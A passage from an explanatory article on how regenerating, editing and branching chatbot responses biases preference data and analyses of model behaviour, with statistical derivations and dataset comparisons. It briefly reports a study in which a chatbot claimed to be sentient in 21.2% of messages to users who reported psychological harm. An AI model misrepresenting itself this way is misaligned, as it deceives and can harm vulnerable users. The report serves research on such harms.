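# How regenerating and branching AI responses biases preference data and judgments of model behaviour

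## What do regenerate and branch features do, and what do the logs keep?

Chat products built on large language models let a user reject a response and ask for another, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue it differently. These features change what a saved conversation can show, because the responses that stay in view are the ones at which users stopped asking. Companies train models on such conversations, researchers study them to learn how chatbots behave, and people post them online as evidence of what a model will do. If users tend to stop when they like a response, the saved conversations over-represent the responses users like. Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that the recorded cases differ from all cases because of how someone chose them.

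### One prompt, many responses

A language model does not hold one fixed answer to each question. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the response ends. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of getting exactly that response is

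$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The model thus defines a probability distribution over responses. Here $x$ is everything the model receives: the latest message, the earlier conversation and any instructions the company adds that the user can't see. How much two responses to the same $x$ differ depends partly on the temperature $T$, a setting that replaces each token's probability $p_i$ with one proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. As $T$ approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token almost every time, and repeated responses become nearly identical.

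A draw is one response sampled from a model for a given prompt, and the first draw is the one the user sees before any regeneration. A model's propensity for a behaviour is the probability that it shows that behaviour in one draw under stated conditions. One draw is weak evidence about a propensity. If a model refuses a certain request in one draw out of twenty, most people who ask it once will not see a refusal.

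### Retrying, editing, branching, rolling back

When a user regenerates a response, the model produces another one from the same prompt and conversation history. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from June 2026, describes a "retry" control for this beneath every response. According to the same page, users can also edit any message they have sent, and "Branch in a new chat" opens a separate chat that continues from a chosen response.

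Editing a prompt changes the model's input $x$, so the new response comes from a different distribution, even though editing looks much like regenerating on the screen. Someone who changes "write a cover letter" to "write a warm cover letter" and gets a warmer letter has learned something about how wording affects responses. If they had regenerated from the original prompt instead, a warmer letter would have shown them how responses vary by chance.

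A branch is one of several continuations from the same point in a conversation. Users can create one by regenerating a response, editing a message or rolling back. Rolling back returns the conversation to an earlier point, and the model no longer receives anything that came after it. Editing an old message includes a rollback because it also removes all later messages from the model's input. Automated audits, in which one model probes another, use rollback deliberately.

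Developers usually store regenerated responses and edited messages as a tree. Ably's *Edit and regenerate*, documentation for people who build chat interfaces, explains that regenerating adds a sibling to the existing response and editing adds a sibling to the existing user message. The originals stay in place, along with everything beneath them. Users do not always realise that the originals are still there. In *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, wthrhonda211 told OpenAI's forum that about 300 messages had disappeared after a single edit, though search still found them. The reply explained that the messages were on another branch and that a small toggle marked 2/2 would bring them back.

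The separate-chat version is newer. OpenAI announced it on September 4, 2025, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just quietly rolled out a game-changing upgrade* described the new chat as an independent conversation that leaves the original intact. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Useful New Feature No Other Chatbot Can Match* adds that its title begins with "Branch" and a line marks where it split off. Claude and Gemini let users switch between versions the way ChatGPT does, according to YourGPT's *Conversation Branching*, but that page documents another company's chat toolkit and makes the comparison only in passing, so it is weak evidence for how either product works in detail.

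Some companies explicitly recommend that users pick a favourite response. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025), which introduced these controls to a programming assistant, advises: "Switch between versions to see which one works best."

The controls have also changed from month to month. In spring 2026 a user complained in the forum thread *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses* that sending a new message locked every earlier one. By June, according to the help page, users could edit and retry anywhere in a conversation. In August another user reported in *Urgent regression* (2026) that the arrows leading to earlier versions vanished after some page reloads. Posters in *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)* thought the older versions were still on OpenAI's servers, because search could find their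 text. One of them relayed that OpenAI's support staff could see the edited history. These are users' accounts, partly second-hand, but they fit the tree structure, in which a branch can be hidden without being deleted.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, which replaced the June page, no longer covers editing, retrying or branching. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for the two months to November 30 list no change to them. The controls probably still work roughly as they did in June, though neither page confirms it.

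These interface details affect the data. The logs may show few branches in a given month only because a button was missing. A user who has seen four responses can return to the second if the interface has arrows for moving between them, but otherwise can only keep the latest or try again.

Regenerating a response keeps the prompt and history the same, but the model may change. In June, ChatGPT could choose automatically between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI moved Plus and Go subscribers to a smaller model after they sent 160 messages in three hours. According to OpenAI's December rules, a user who reaches a limit on the reasoning modes may continue with another available model. Old chats also run on newer models when reopened. Treating two sibling responses as draws from one distribution therefore requires first checking which model produced each.

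### The selection problem in a small example

Suppose 100 people each ask a model to comment on their business plan. The model praises the plan in 40% of responses and criticises it in 60%. Everyone who gets praise keeps it. Of those who get criticism, half keep it and half regenerate once, then stop whether the new response is praise or criticism.

On average, the first draws contain 40 cases of praise and 60 of criticism. Thirty people regenerate, and their new draws contain 12 cases of praise and 18 of criticism. The visible conversations then contain 52 cases of praise and 48 of criticism, so an analyst who reads only these would conclude that the model praises 52% of the time. The model's rate is still 40%, both in the first draws alone and across all 130 draws, 52 of which were praise.

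The kept response is the draw at which a user stops, and it stays in the visible conversation. The acceptance probability is the chance that a given user keeps a given response instead of regenerating it. On the first draw here, it is 1 for praise and one half for criticism, and this difference causes all of the distortion. If users had regenerated praise and criticism equally often, the kept responses would also have been 40% praise. The stopping rule determines when sampling ends, even if nobody has stated it. Optional stopping, an old problem in statistics, means ending data collection at a moment that depends on the data seen so far. The retry rate is the share of responses that users regenerated at least once, which is 30% when counted over the 100 original requests. Developers can also use the retry rate as a training signal.

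If the company wants to train on this material, it can turn each regeneration into a preference pair, meaning two responses to one prompt, with one marked as preferred. The obvious choice is to mark the second response as preferred, since the user asked for something other than the first and then stopped. The company would use these pairs to train a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score responses, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

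The example yields 30 pairs. In 18, both responses are critical. The other 12 rank praise above criticism, and none rank criticism above praise, because nobody regenerated praise. Every pair that compares the two therefore trains the reward model to favour praise. Yet 30 of the 60 people who first received criticism kept it, and they contribute no pairs. The 18 who stopped at a second critical response may have preferred it to the first or may simply have given up, and the pair looks the same either way.

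### What ChatGPT's export keeps

How much of this an analyst can undo depends on what the logs record. ChatGPT's export is comparatively detailed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, found that ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree. Regenerating creates sibling responses, editing and resending a message starts a new branch from that point, and the model's use of tools or retrieval can add further nodes, so an analyst can't count regenerations just by counting forks.

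For their analysis they needed one thread per conversation. Where the export marked a current node, they followed its parents back to the start. Otherwise they used the longest chain of messages. They also left out nodes that the interface hides from users, but noted that these can influence the visible reply.

In an invented example, a user asks for a letter and regenerates the response twice, which puts three responses under one message. Under the third response, the user asks for a shorter version and gets one, then edits that request and gets another. The reduction removes four of the tree's eight messages and keeps only the current path: the original request, the third response, the edited follow-up and its answer.

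The reduction to a single path suits a study that codes messages in context, but the counts then cover only the retained paths. Moore and colleagues found that the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages on those paths. The share among all generated responses would be lower if participants regenerated responses in which the chatbot denied being sentient, and higher if claims of sentience alarmed them and they regenerated those. The fallback rule, which chooses the deepest leaf when the export lacks a current node, favours the longest branch. This could affect the study's measurements of conversation length, depending on how often the rule was used.

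Ten of the 19 participants supplied files in the official JSON format, which contain about nine tenths of the messages. These files include timestamps and the model's name, so for most of this material, anyone with the originals could count the discarded sibling messages and put them in order. In practice, only the research team can do this, because it is withholding the full logs to protect the participants. Eight other participants sent PDF or Word files, which presumably contain only what the screen showed.

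The current node marks where a conversation stands, but the user may not have been satisfied with the response there. If someone regenerates a response four times, gives up and closes the window, the fifth response is the current one. When a user chooses "Branch in a new chat", the opening messages appear in both the original chat and the new one, so an analyst who treats the chats as unrelated counts those messages twice. It is unknown whether the export links the two chats.

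### Votes, linked turns and published links

On Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by visitors' votes, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models respond side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". In the open-source code from around the start of 2024, the Regenerate button clears the last response on both sides and asks both models for new ones. The default temperature was 0.7, so the new responses would normally differ from the old. When the visitor votes, the program records the type of vote, the two models, both conversations as they stand at that moment, the time and the visitor's IP address.

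The vote therefore applies to the later pair. The vote record contains neither the earlier pair nor a count of how often the visitor regenerated, although other parts of the program may have logged the cleared responses separately. The button also replaces both responses, so a visitor who disliked only one loses the other too. A visitor who dislikes both can press "both are bad", which the vote log records as a judgment, or regenerate, which clears the pair for a new comparison without adding a judgment to that log. This describes the older open-source version. How the site treats a regenerated pair today is unknown.

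WildChat is a collection of conversations between the public and OpenAI's models. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WILDCHAT*, offered free access to ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the transcripts. Their server handled one turn at a time. Each turn consisted of a request, which included the whole conversation so far, and the response to it. They linked the 2,713,695 turns they collected into 1,054,528 conversations by matching the earlier text, the IP address and the browser's technical headers. They relaxed the IP address condition when the address changed partway through a conversation.

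If the same history has two responses and the user continues from the second, the next request contains that response in its history, so this procedure attaches the rest of the conversation to it. The first response has no successor. It could become a separate conversation with the same opening, or it could be dropped. Zhao and colleagues do not describe this case. About 59% of the conversations have a single turn, so a leftover first response would be hard to tell from an ordinary short exchange.

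Some turns may be missing from the public release, but the totals don't show which. The release has 2,639,415 turns, 74,280 fewer than the server collected. The team held back 14,743 conversations for a benchmark, but these would have to average about five turns each to explain the difference, twice the average in the release. We also don't know how often users regenerated responses. The interface had a text field and a "Run" button, so users could at least have sent the same message again.

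ShareChat is a dataset of conversations that users chose to publish. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's sharing feature creates a link to a read-only copy of a conversation. Other chatbots have similar links. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for these links, opened each page in an automated browser and extracted the text. They gathered 142,808 conversations from five services, about 72% of them from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude.

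Sharing adds a second selection on top of any made through regeneration. A user first settles on a response and later judges the conversation worth showing to others. The data is then filtered again, because it includes only conversations whose links the archive captured. Yan and colleagues see an advantage in the method because people who did not know they were in a study had no reason to behave differently for researchers. That is a fair point about how people write their messages, but it doesn't address the selection in which conversations they publish.

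The published conversations in ShareChat average 4.62 turns, compared with 1.61 in the larger, more recent version of WildChat. OpenAI's moderation tool flags 2.9% of ShareChat's user turns as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat as Zhao and colleagues first measured it. People may well choose not to share short failures and embarrassing requests. But Zhao and colleagues suspect that their anonymous, account-free service attracted more toxic use than usual, and the two collections cover different products, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of publishing. An automated judge also found that ChatGPT had fully met 83% of the user intentions in ShareChat, but selective sharing may have inflated that figure, since a user whose request failed has less reason to share the link.

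To correct for regeneration, an analyst would want every generated response, their order, the user's reason for asking again, and the sessions that ended in frustration.

| Record | All draws | Order of draws | Reason for regenerating | Abandoned sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT export (files collected to January 2026) | Yes, as sibling responses | Yes, from timestamps in JSON files | Unknown | Unknown |
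| Single-path logs of Moore and colleagues | No, one path only | No | Only if the user wrote it in a message | Unknown |
| Chatbot Arena votes (older code) | No, latest pair only | No | No | No, unless the visitor voted or clicked "Share" |
| WildChat | Unknown after linking | Unknown | Unknown | Included, but why the user stopped is unknown |
| ShareChat | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Only if the user published them |

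## What does sampling until satisfied do to an estimate?

An analyst who knows how users decide to stop can calculate how the responses they keep differ from the model's ordinary output. In the simplest case, one user samples responses to one prompt, and each response is an independent draw from the same distribution $p(y)$. The user keeps a response $y$ with acceptance probability $a(y)$, regenerates otherwise, and never gives up. Few real users behave this regularly, but these assumptions give exact results and make it easier to see what changes when one of them fails.

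### The distribution of kept responses

Averaging the acceptance probability over everything the model might produce gives

$$A = \sum_y p(y)\,a(y),$$

which is the chance that the user keeps a draw they have not yet seen. To keep a particular response $y$ on draw $n$, the user must first reject $n-1$ draws, which happens with probability $(1-A)^{n-1}$, and must then receive $y$ and accept it. Adding up over every possible $n$ gives the distribution of kept responses:

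$$q(y) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (1-A)^{n-1}\, p(y)\,a(y) = \frac{p(y)\,a(y)}{A}.$$

The number of draws $N$ follows a geometric distribution, $P(N=n) = (1-A)^{n-1}A$, with mean $1/A$. A user who accepts one response in ten needs ten draws on average.

In this model, a response kept on the first draw has the same distribution as one kept on the tenth, because the factor $(1-A)^{n-1}$ is the same for every $y$. Discarding every conversation that contains a regeneration therefore doesn't leave typical responses, because users also accepted the ones that remain. A fair sample of first draws has to include the ones that users rejected.

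Only relative acceptance probabilities affect $q$. If a user becomes twice as fussy about everything, so that every $a(y)$ halves, they regenerate more often but end up keeping the same mix of responses. A high retry rate is therefore compatible with no distortion at all. For any feature $f(y)$ that an analyst can score, such as 1 for praise and 0 for criticism, the distortion is the covariance between the feature and acceptance, divided by $A$:

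$$E_q[f] - E_p[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(f, a)}{A}.$$

In the business-plan example, users kept all of the praise and half of the criticism on the first draw, so $A = 0.7$ and the covariance is 0.12. Praise made up 40% of the model's output and 52% of the kept responses when users stopped after one retry. If they had instead kept retrying by the same standard until they accepted a response, praise would have made up 57% of the kept responses.

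### How far do kept responses move from the model?

Researchers often measure the gap between two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of $\ln[q(y)/p(y)]$ over kept responses, in nats. Suppose the user keeps every acceptable response and rejects every unacceptable one. Each acceptable response then becomes $1/A$ times as common, so the divergence is exactly $-\ln A$, or 2.30 nats at $A = 0.1$. If acceptance probabilities $a(y)$ can also fall between 0 and 1, the divergence is $E_q[\ln a(y)] - \ln A$, which can't exceed $-\ln A$ because no acceptance probability exceeds 1.

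Best-of-n sampling is a close relative. Someone generates a fixed number $n$ of responses and keeps the best, as a user might do by regenerating nine times and then using the arrows to go back to a favourite. Rank all possible responses from worst to best and let $u$ be a response's position between 0 and 1. If ties are negligible, the position of the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, and its divergence from an ordinary draw is

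$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 1.40 nats at $n = 10$. Researchers had treated this formula as exact for language models until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many draws someone takes, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every single response is improbable and $n$ is small enough that repeats are rare. Long free-text answers usually meet this condition and one-word answers usually don't.

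A user who regenerates until a response falls in the model's top tenth takes ten draws on average, the same number as best-of-ten, but the responses they accept differ more from the model's usual output. The best of ten draws falls outside the top tenth with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and in those cases the threshold user would keep drawing. On average, the threshold user's response beats 95% of fresh draws. The best-of-ten response beats $10/11$ of them, or 91%, which Beirami and colleagues show is the maximum for that method.

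The divergence can be small even when selection makes a rare behaviour much more common. Suppose a model gives a startling response in one draw out of a thousand, and a user keeps every startling response but only a tenth of the others. The startling behaviour then appears in about 1% of kept responses, ten times its propensity, yet the divergence is only 0.014 nats. The ratio $q(y)/p(y) = a(y)/A$, which cannot exceed $1/A$, is more useful for claims about particular behaviours.

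### Four estimates from one log

The discussion so far has covered only one prompt. When prompts differ in difficulty, an analyst who averages the draws the wrong way can get a misleading estimate, even from a log that contains every draw.

Suppose a log holds 1,000 sessions, each with its own prompt. In half of them, the user has a 0.9 probability of accepting any given response, and in the other half the probability is 0.1. Every user regenerates until they accept a response. The analyst wants to estimate the average acceptance probability across prompts, which is 0.50.

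| Estimate | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first draws accepted | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share of all draws accepted, pooled | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Average of each session's own share | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Share of kept responses accepted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first draws give the correct estimate because every session contributes exactly one, whatever happens next. Users accept about 450 of the 500 first draws on easy prompts and 50 of the 500 on hard ones.

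Pooling all the draws gives each prompt a weight proportional to how often users retried it. The easy sessions take 1.11 draws each on average and the hard ones take 10, so hard prompts account for half of the sessions but nine tenths of the draws. The log ends up with 1,000 acceptances in about 5,556 draws. The result is the harmonic mean of the two acceptance probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{E[N]} = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{0.9} + \frac{1}{0.1}} = 0.18.$$

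This correctly measures a different quantity, the share of the company's generated responses that users accept. In the business-plan example, pooling the 130 draws gave the model's true rate of 40% because every user had the same prompt. Users decide whether to ask for another draw before they see it, so each draw is a fair sample for its own prompt, and pooling distorts only the mix of prompts. An analyst who can tell which sessions share a prompt, or at least an acceptance probability, can bring the estimate back to 0.50 by pooling within each group and then averaging the groups.

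Averaging each session's own share looks like a way to give every prompt equal weight, and it does, but the shares themselves are biased. A session with $N$ draws contains one acceptance, so its share is $1/N$. The expected share is

$$E\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-A)^{n-1}A}{n} = \frac{-A \ln A}{1-A}.$$

At $A = 0.9$ this is 0.948, and at $A = 0.1$ it is 0.256, more than two and a half times the true value. A session that happens to succeed on the first try scores 1, and a session with a long run of rejections can't score below 0 to offset it. As more sessions are collected, the estimate converges on 0.60.

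The estimate from the kept responses is 1.00 because every session ends in an acceptance. It would still be 1.00 if the model were ten times worse, as long as users kept trying.

In the same log, users accept 50% of first draws, 18% of second draws and 11% of third draws. The rate falls because users accept the first response to most of the easy prompts, so later draws come almost entirely from hard ones. An analyst who plots acceptance by attempt could wrongly conclude that the model is getting worse or that users are losing patience.

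### What the number of draws adds

If a log recorded how many draws each session took but not which prompts were similar, the analyst might hope that $N$ contained more information about $A$ than the fate of the first draw does. For an unbiased estimate, one that averages out to the true value whatever that value is, it adds nothing. Suppose $g(N)$ is an unbiased estimate of $A$. Then for every possible $A$,

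$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} g(n)\,(1-A)^{n-1}A = A.$$

Dividing by $A$ leaves

$$g(1) + g(2)(1-A) + g(3)(1-A)^2 + \dots = 1.$$

Two power series that agree over a range of values must have the same coefficients, so $g(1) = 1$ and $g(n) = 0$ for every larger $n$. The only unbiased estimate based on $N$ is therefore 1 if the first draw was accepted and 0 if the session took more draws, whether two or forty.

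This is a special case of a theorem that DeGroot proved in 1959. As *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) sets out, sampling until a fixed number of successes allows an unbiased estimate of a quantity only if that quantity has a Taylor series in $1-A$ that is valid whenever $|1-A| < 1$. The quantity $1/A$ has one, and its unbiased estimate is simply $N$. So does $\ln A$. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) uses the rule "draw until the first success" for exactly this purpose. The estimate of $\ln A$ is

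$$-\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-1}\right),$$

or 0 if the user accepts the first draw. For users with hard thresholds, $-\ln A$ is also the divergence between kept responses and the model. A log of retry counts therefore lets an analyst estimate the average size of the distortion across many different prompts without seeing a single rejected response. A session with four draws contributes $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}$, about 1.83 nats. For users with softer preferences, the average estimates an upper limit on the divergence.

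Several acceptances at the same $A$ make more of the data usable. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked on this problem to save labour when counting things under a microscope. *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945) points out that counting 1,000 blood cells would put the frequency of a common type at 20%, give or take 1.3 points, which is needlessly precise for many purposes. The same count would put a rare type at 1%, give or take 0.31 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish from an estimate of 2%. The solution is to count until a set number $r$ of the wanted cells has turned up, a procedure statisticians now call inverse binomial sampling.

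The obvious estimate is $r/N$, where $N$ now counts all the draws up to the $r$-th success, but it is too high on average. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that

$$\frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

is unbiased for $r$ of at least 2. The last draw is always a success, because the stopping rule says so, and the estimate leaves it out. According to Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, no other unbiased estimate has a lower variance. With a single acceptance the formula becomes $0/(N-1)$, which is 0 whenever the user needed more than one draw and undefined when the first draw succeeded. The power-series argument fills the gap with a 1.

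Suppose ten users with the same standards send the same prompt and need 50 draws in total before all of them are satisfied. The raw share is 10/50, or 0.20, and Haldane's estimate is 9/49, or 0.18. His approximate variance formula, $r(N-r)/[N^2(N-1)]$, gives a standard error of 0.057. Using only the ten first draws would give a standard error of about 0.13 if the true rate were 0.2. The later draws are therefore useful when the analyst knows that the sessions share one acceptance probability. If the sessions have different probabilities, pooling them brings back the weighting problem that produced the estimate of 0.18 in the log of easy and hard prompts.

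### The dispute over stopping rules

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether an analyst needs to know why data collection ended. The classical worry is that stopping at a chosen moment makes significance tests unreliable. When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level should give a false positive only 5% of the time, but the rate climbs if a researcher tests after every batch of data and stops at the first significant result. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, put it at 14% for five tests, 19% for ten and 37% for a hundred, and with unlimited testing a false positive becomes certain. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* traces the calculation through work by Armitage and colleagues in the 1950s and 1960s. In a recent simulation, Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs,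 and Guarantees*, found a similar rate of 37.6% after a hundred tests.

The usual remedy is a stricter test at each look. Pocock calculated that a researcher who plans five looks should require a p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no difference) below 0.0158 at each one. In his example of a lymphoma trial, 23 of 67 patients responded to one drug combination and 31 of 59 to another. That difference passes an ordinary 5% test but fails the stricter one, and he called the second combination's advantage interesting but inconclusive. Other methods, such as e-processes, limit the error rate however often the researcher looks.

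Many Bayesians think the rule for ending data collection is irrelevant to interpreting the data. Edwards, Lindman and Savage argued this in 1963, adding that a researcher may quite properly stop on proving a point or on running out of money or patience. Fletcher, who disagrees with them, illustrates the dispute with fruit flies in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (2023). Two researchers each catch twelve flies, nine with white eyes and three with red, and test whether the colours are equally common. One had planned to catch twelve flies, and the other had planned to stop at the third red-eyed one. The p-value is about 0.07 for the first researcher and 0.03 for the second, so only the second can reject equal numbers at the 5% level, although their data are the same. If $\theta$ is the proportion of white-eyed flies, the data enter a Bayesian calculation through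 $\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$ in both cases, so the conclusion is the same.

A session of regenerated responses fits this pattern if the log keeps every draw. Let $\theta$ be something unknown about the model, such as its propensity to praise business plans. The probability of the whole session is

$$\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i)\right] \times \left[a(y_N)\prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\bigl(1-a(y_i)\bigr)\right].$$

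The first bracket describes the model and the second describes the user. The second doesn't contain $\theta$, so it cancels when a Bayesian compares two values of $\theta$. As *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains for tests in general, a stopping rule makes some data especially likely, but it does so equally under both hypotheses.

The cancellation requires that the user's behaviour provide no information about $\theta$ beyond what is in the logged responses. Fletcher includes this requirement in his definition of the principle, and chat users could easily violate it. Someone who has seen a model write good sonnets elsewhere may persist through six bad ones, while a newcomer gives up after two. How long a user persists is then evidence about the model, and an analyst who ignores it loses information.

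Critics also object to the principle when its conditions do hold. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) argues that a researcher who is allowed to try again until the data look bad enough for the null hypothesis has not tested the alternative severely. Fletcher objects that, under the principle, an experiment can strongly confirm a hypothesis that it was likely to confirm even if the hypothesis were false. The statistician George Barnard had proposed in 1947 that stopping rules were irrelevant, but he limited this claim to certain circumstances in a discussion reprinted in *Barnard's Birthday* (2013).

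The Bayesian claim also depends on the prior, the distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder simulated tests in which sampling continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or the sample reached 25 observations, and the reported odds stayed accurate. De Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, reproduced his result but noted that he had generated the true effects from the prior. Most applied Bayesians use default priors for convenience and wouldn't claim to believe them. In a 2017 preprint of the same work, *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, they fixed the true effect at a plausible value instead. The reported odds were then slightly off at a fixed sample size and much further off under optional stopping.

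One of de Heide and Grünwald's examples, which applies directly to retries, uses Jeffreys' prior, a common default for an unknown probability $\theta$. When the sample size is fixed, this prior is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$, which makes values within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as probable as values between 0.49 and 0.51. When they offered several Bayesians a bet on those terms, most refused. The prior also changes with the stopping rule. If sampling ends at a success, it becomes proportional to $1/(\theta\sqrt{1-\theta})$. If a user rejects three draws and keeps the fourth, the fixed-sample prior gives an average acceptance probability of 0.30, and the prior for stopping at a success gives 0.22. An analyst who uses this default therefore has to know the stopping rule. An analyst whose prior reflects their actual beliefs can ignore the rule, but their estimate from a single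 session will depend heavily on that prior.

### Deleting the rejected draws

The dispute concerns researchers who stop when they like the result and then analyse everything they collected. A saved chat that shows only the kept response has a second fault, because the other draws have been removed. Patra and Jha separate the two in their account of study design, using "monitoring" for when researchers look at the data and decide to stop, and "selection" for what they report.

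Monitoring can be harmless in practice when the analyst keeps all the data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested software that ends a model evaluation once its estimates are precise enough or have almost stopped getting more precise, and counts every trial up to that point. In nine settings, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials, and the scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The software does not stop because a score looks good, but it does sample for longer when performance is below about 1%, so as not to miss rare successes.

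Deletion changes the probability of the data. If the log keeps only the accepted response, the probability of seeing $y$ is

$$\frac{p_\theta(y)\,a(y)}{A_\theta}, \qquad A_\theta = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,a(y).$$

The acceptance probability $a(y)$ still cancels when a Bayesian compares two values of $\theta$, but $A_\theta$ doesn't, because it is higher for a model that often produces acceptable responses than for one that rarely does. An analyst can't justify leaving out $A_\theta$ by appealing to the irrelevance of stopping rules.

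Treating the final responses as ordinary draws can cause a very large error. Suppose ten users regenerate until they get praise, and the log keeps only their ten final responses. An analyst wants to know whether the model's probability of giving praise is 0.8 or 0.4. If the analyst treats the responses as ordinary draws, each one favours 0.8 by a factor of 2, and all ten together favour it by 1,024 to 1. The correct factor is 1, because these users would have ended up with ten pieces of praise in either case.

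Restoring the retry counts fixes this example, even without the deleted text. If the ten users needed 25 draws in total, the analyst knows that 15 were not praise. The evidence then favours 0.4 by about 14,000 to 1.

With softer preferences, the analyst needs to know how users choose. The odds of praise among kept responses are the model's odds multiplied by the ratio of the two acceptance probabilities:

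$$\frac{q(\text{praise})}{q(\text{criticism})} = \frac{p(\text{praise})}{p(\text{criticism})} \times \frac{a(\text{praise})}{a(\text{criticism})}.$$

Suppose 57% of the responses users keep are praise. The model may praise 40% of the time, with users twice as likely to keep praise as criticism, or it may praise 57% of the time, with users equally likely to keep either. Collecting more kept responses can't distinguish these explanations, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as first draws, retry counts or an experiment on how people choose.

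### When the draws are not independent

All of these results assume that each draw comes from the same distribution, unaffected by earlier draws. The regenerate button roughly meets this assumption if the product uses the same model and sends the same prompt and history each time. Typing "try again" as a new message doesn't, because the rejected response and the complaint become part of the model's input.

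Suppose the 30 people who retried in the business-plan example had typed "that seems harsh, try again" instead of regenerating, and the model then praised the plan 70% of the time. Of those 30, 21 would have received praise instead of 12. Praise would make up 61% of the final responses, 47% of all 130 draws, and still 40% of the first draws. Pooling all the draws gave the correct 40% when users regenerated, but here it mixes the model's rate of praise for a fresh request with its rate after a complaint.

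Editing the prompt has a similar effect. Suppose a user's original prompt produces an acceptable response 10% of the time. If the first response is unacceptable, they improve the wording, which raises the rate to 50%, and regenerate until satisfied. They need 2.8 draws on average, and $1/2.8$ is 0.36, which is neither prompt's acceptance rate. An analyst who stores the prompt with each draw can estimate the two rates separately. Comparing original and edited prompts across many users is harder, because people edit prompts that have just failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, and the next draw would probably have been better even without the edit.

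Users who tire cause a different problem. The draws may still be independent, but the acceptance probability now depends on the attempt. Write $a_k(y)$ for the chance of keeping $y$ on attempt $k$, and $S_{k-1}$ for the chance of rejecting everything before it. The kept responses then follow

$$q(y) = p(y)\sum_{k} S_{k-1}\,a_k(y).$$

If standards fall until the user accepts anything, responses kept on late attempts resemble ordinary draws, and those kept early are more selected. This happened with the business-plan users, who all accepted whatever came second, so praise rose to 52% instead of 57%. Standards might also rise if a good paragraph in a rejected draft shows the user what the model can do. Economists' search models are one account of how a person's standard should depend on the effort of another attempt. First draws remain a fair sample whichever way standards move, and so do pooled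 draws for a single prompt.

Some users leave without keeping any response. *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* (2008) covers the statistical version, in which sampling ends at a target number of successes or a maximum number of draws, and notes that theorists had paid it little attention even though it is the version people use in practice. For chat logs, the most important question is whether the log keeps the abandoned sessions. If users in the earlier example of 1,000 sessions with easy and hard prompts now leave after three rejections, almost all of the easy sessions end in an acceptance, but only 27% of the hard ones do. If the log drops the rest, about 635 sessions remain, and 79% of them are easy. Even the acceptance rate for first draws is then wrong, since users accepted the first draw in 500 of those 635 sessions, or 79%, when the true average is 50%.

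## How does regeneration distort the comparisons a reward model learns from?

When users choose which responses to keep, they distort any average over those responses. But a reward model learns from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, and these can still be accurate when the average is badly distorted. Whether they are depends largely on whether the people who regenerate most share the tastes of everyone else.

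### From a log to pairs

The simplest way to build preference pairs from a log is to mark the kept response as better than each response the user regenerated before it. If the user keeps the fourth response, this gives three pairs, with the fourth response preferred in each. Pipkin 10K DPO, a dataset on the model- and data-sharing site Hugging Face, pairs chosen and rejected responses from users' regenerations, many of them in role-play. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on such pairs without a separate reward model. Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon*, a help page for a text-adventure game, describes plans for a research dataset based on players' edits and use of the retry button. An undated practitioners' blog, *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, reports training on "swipes" between alternative responses and warns that user preference data is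 noisy and needs a lot of filtering.

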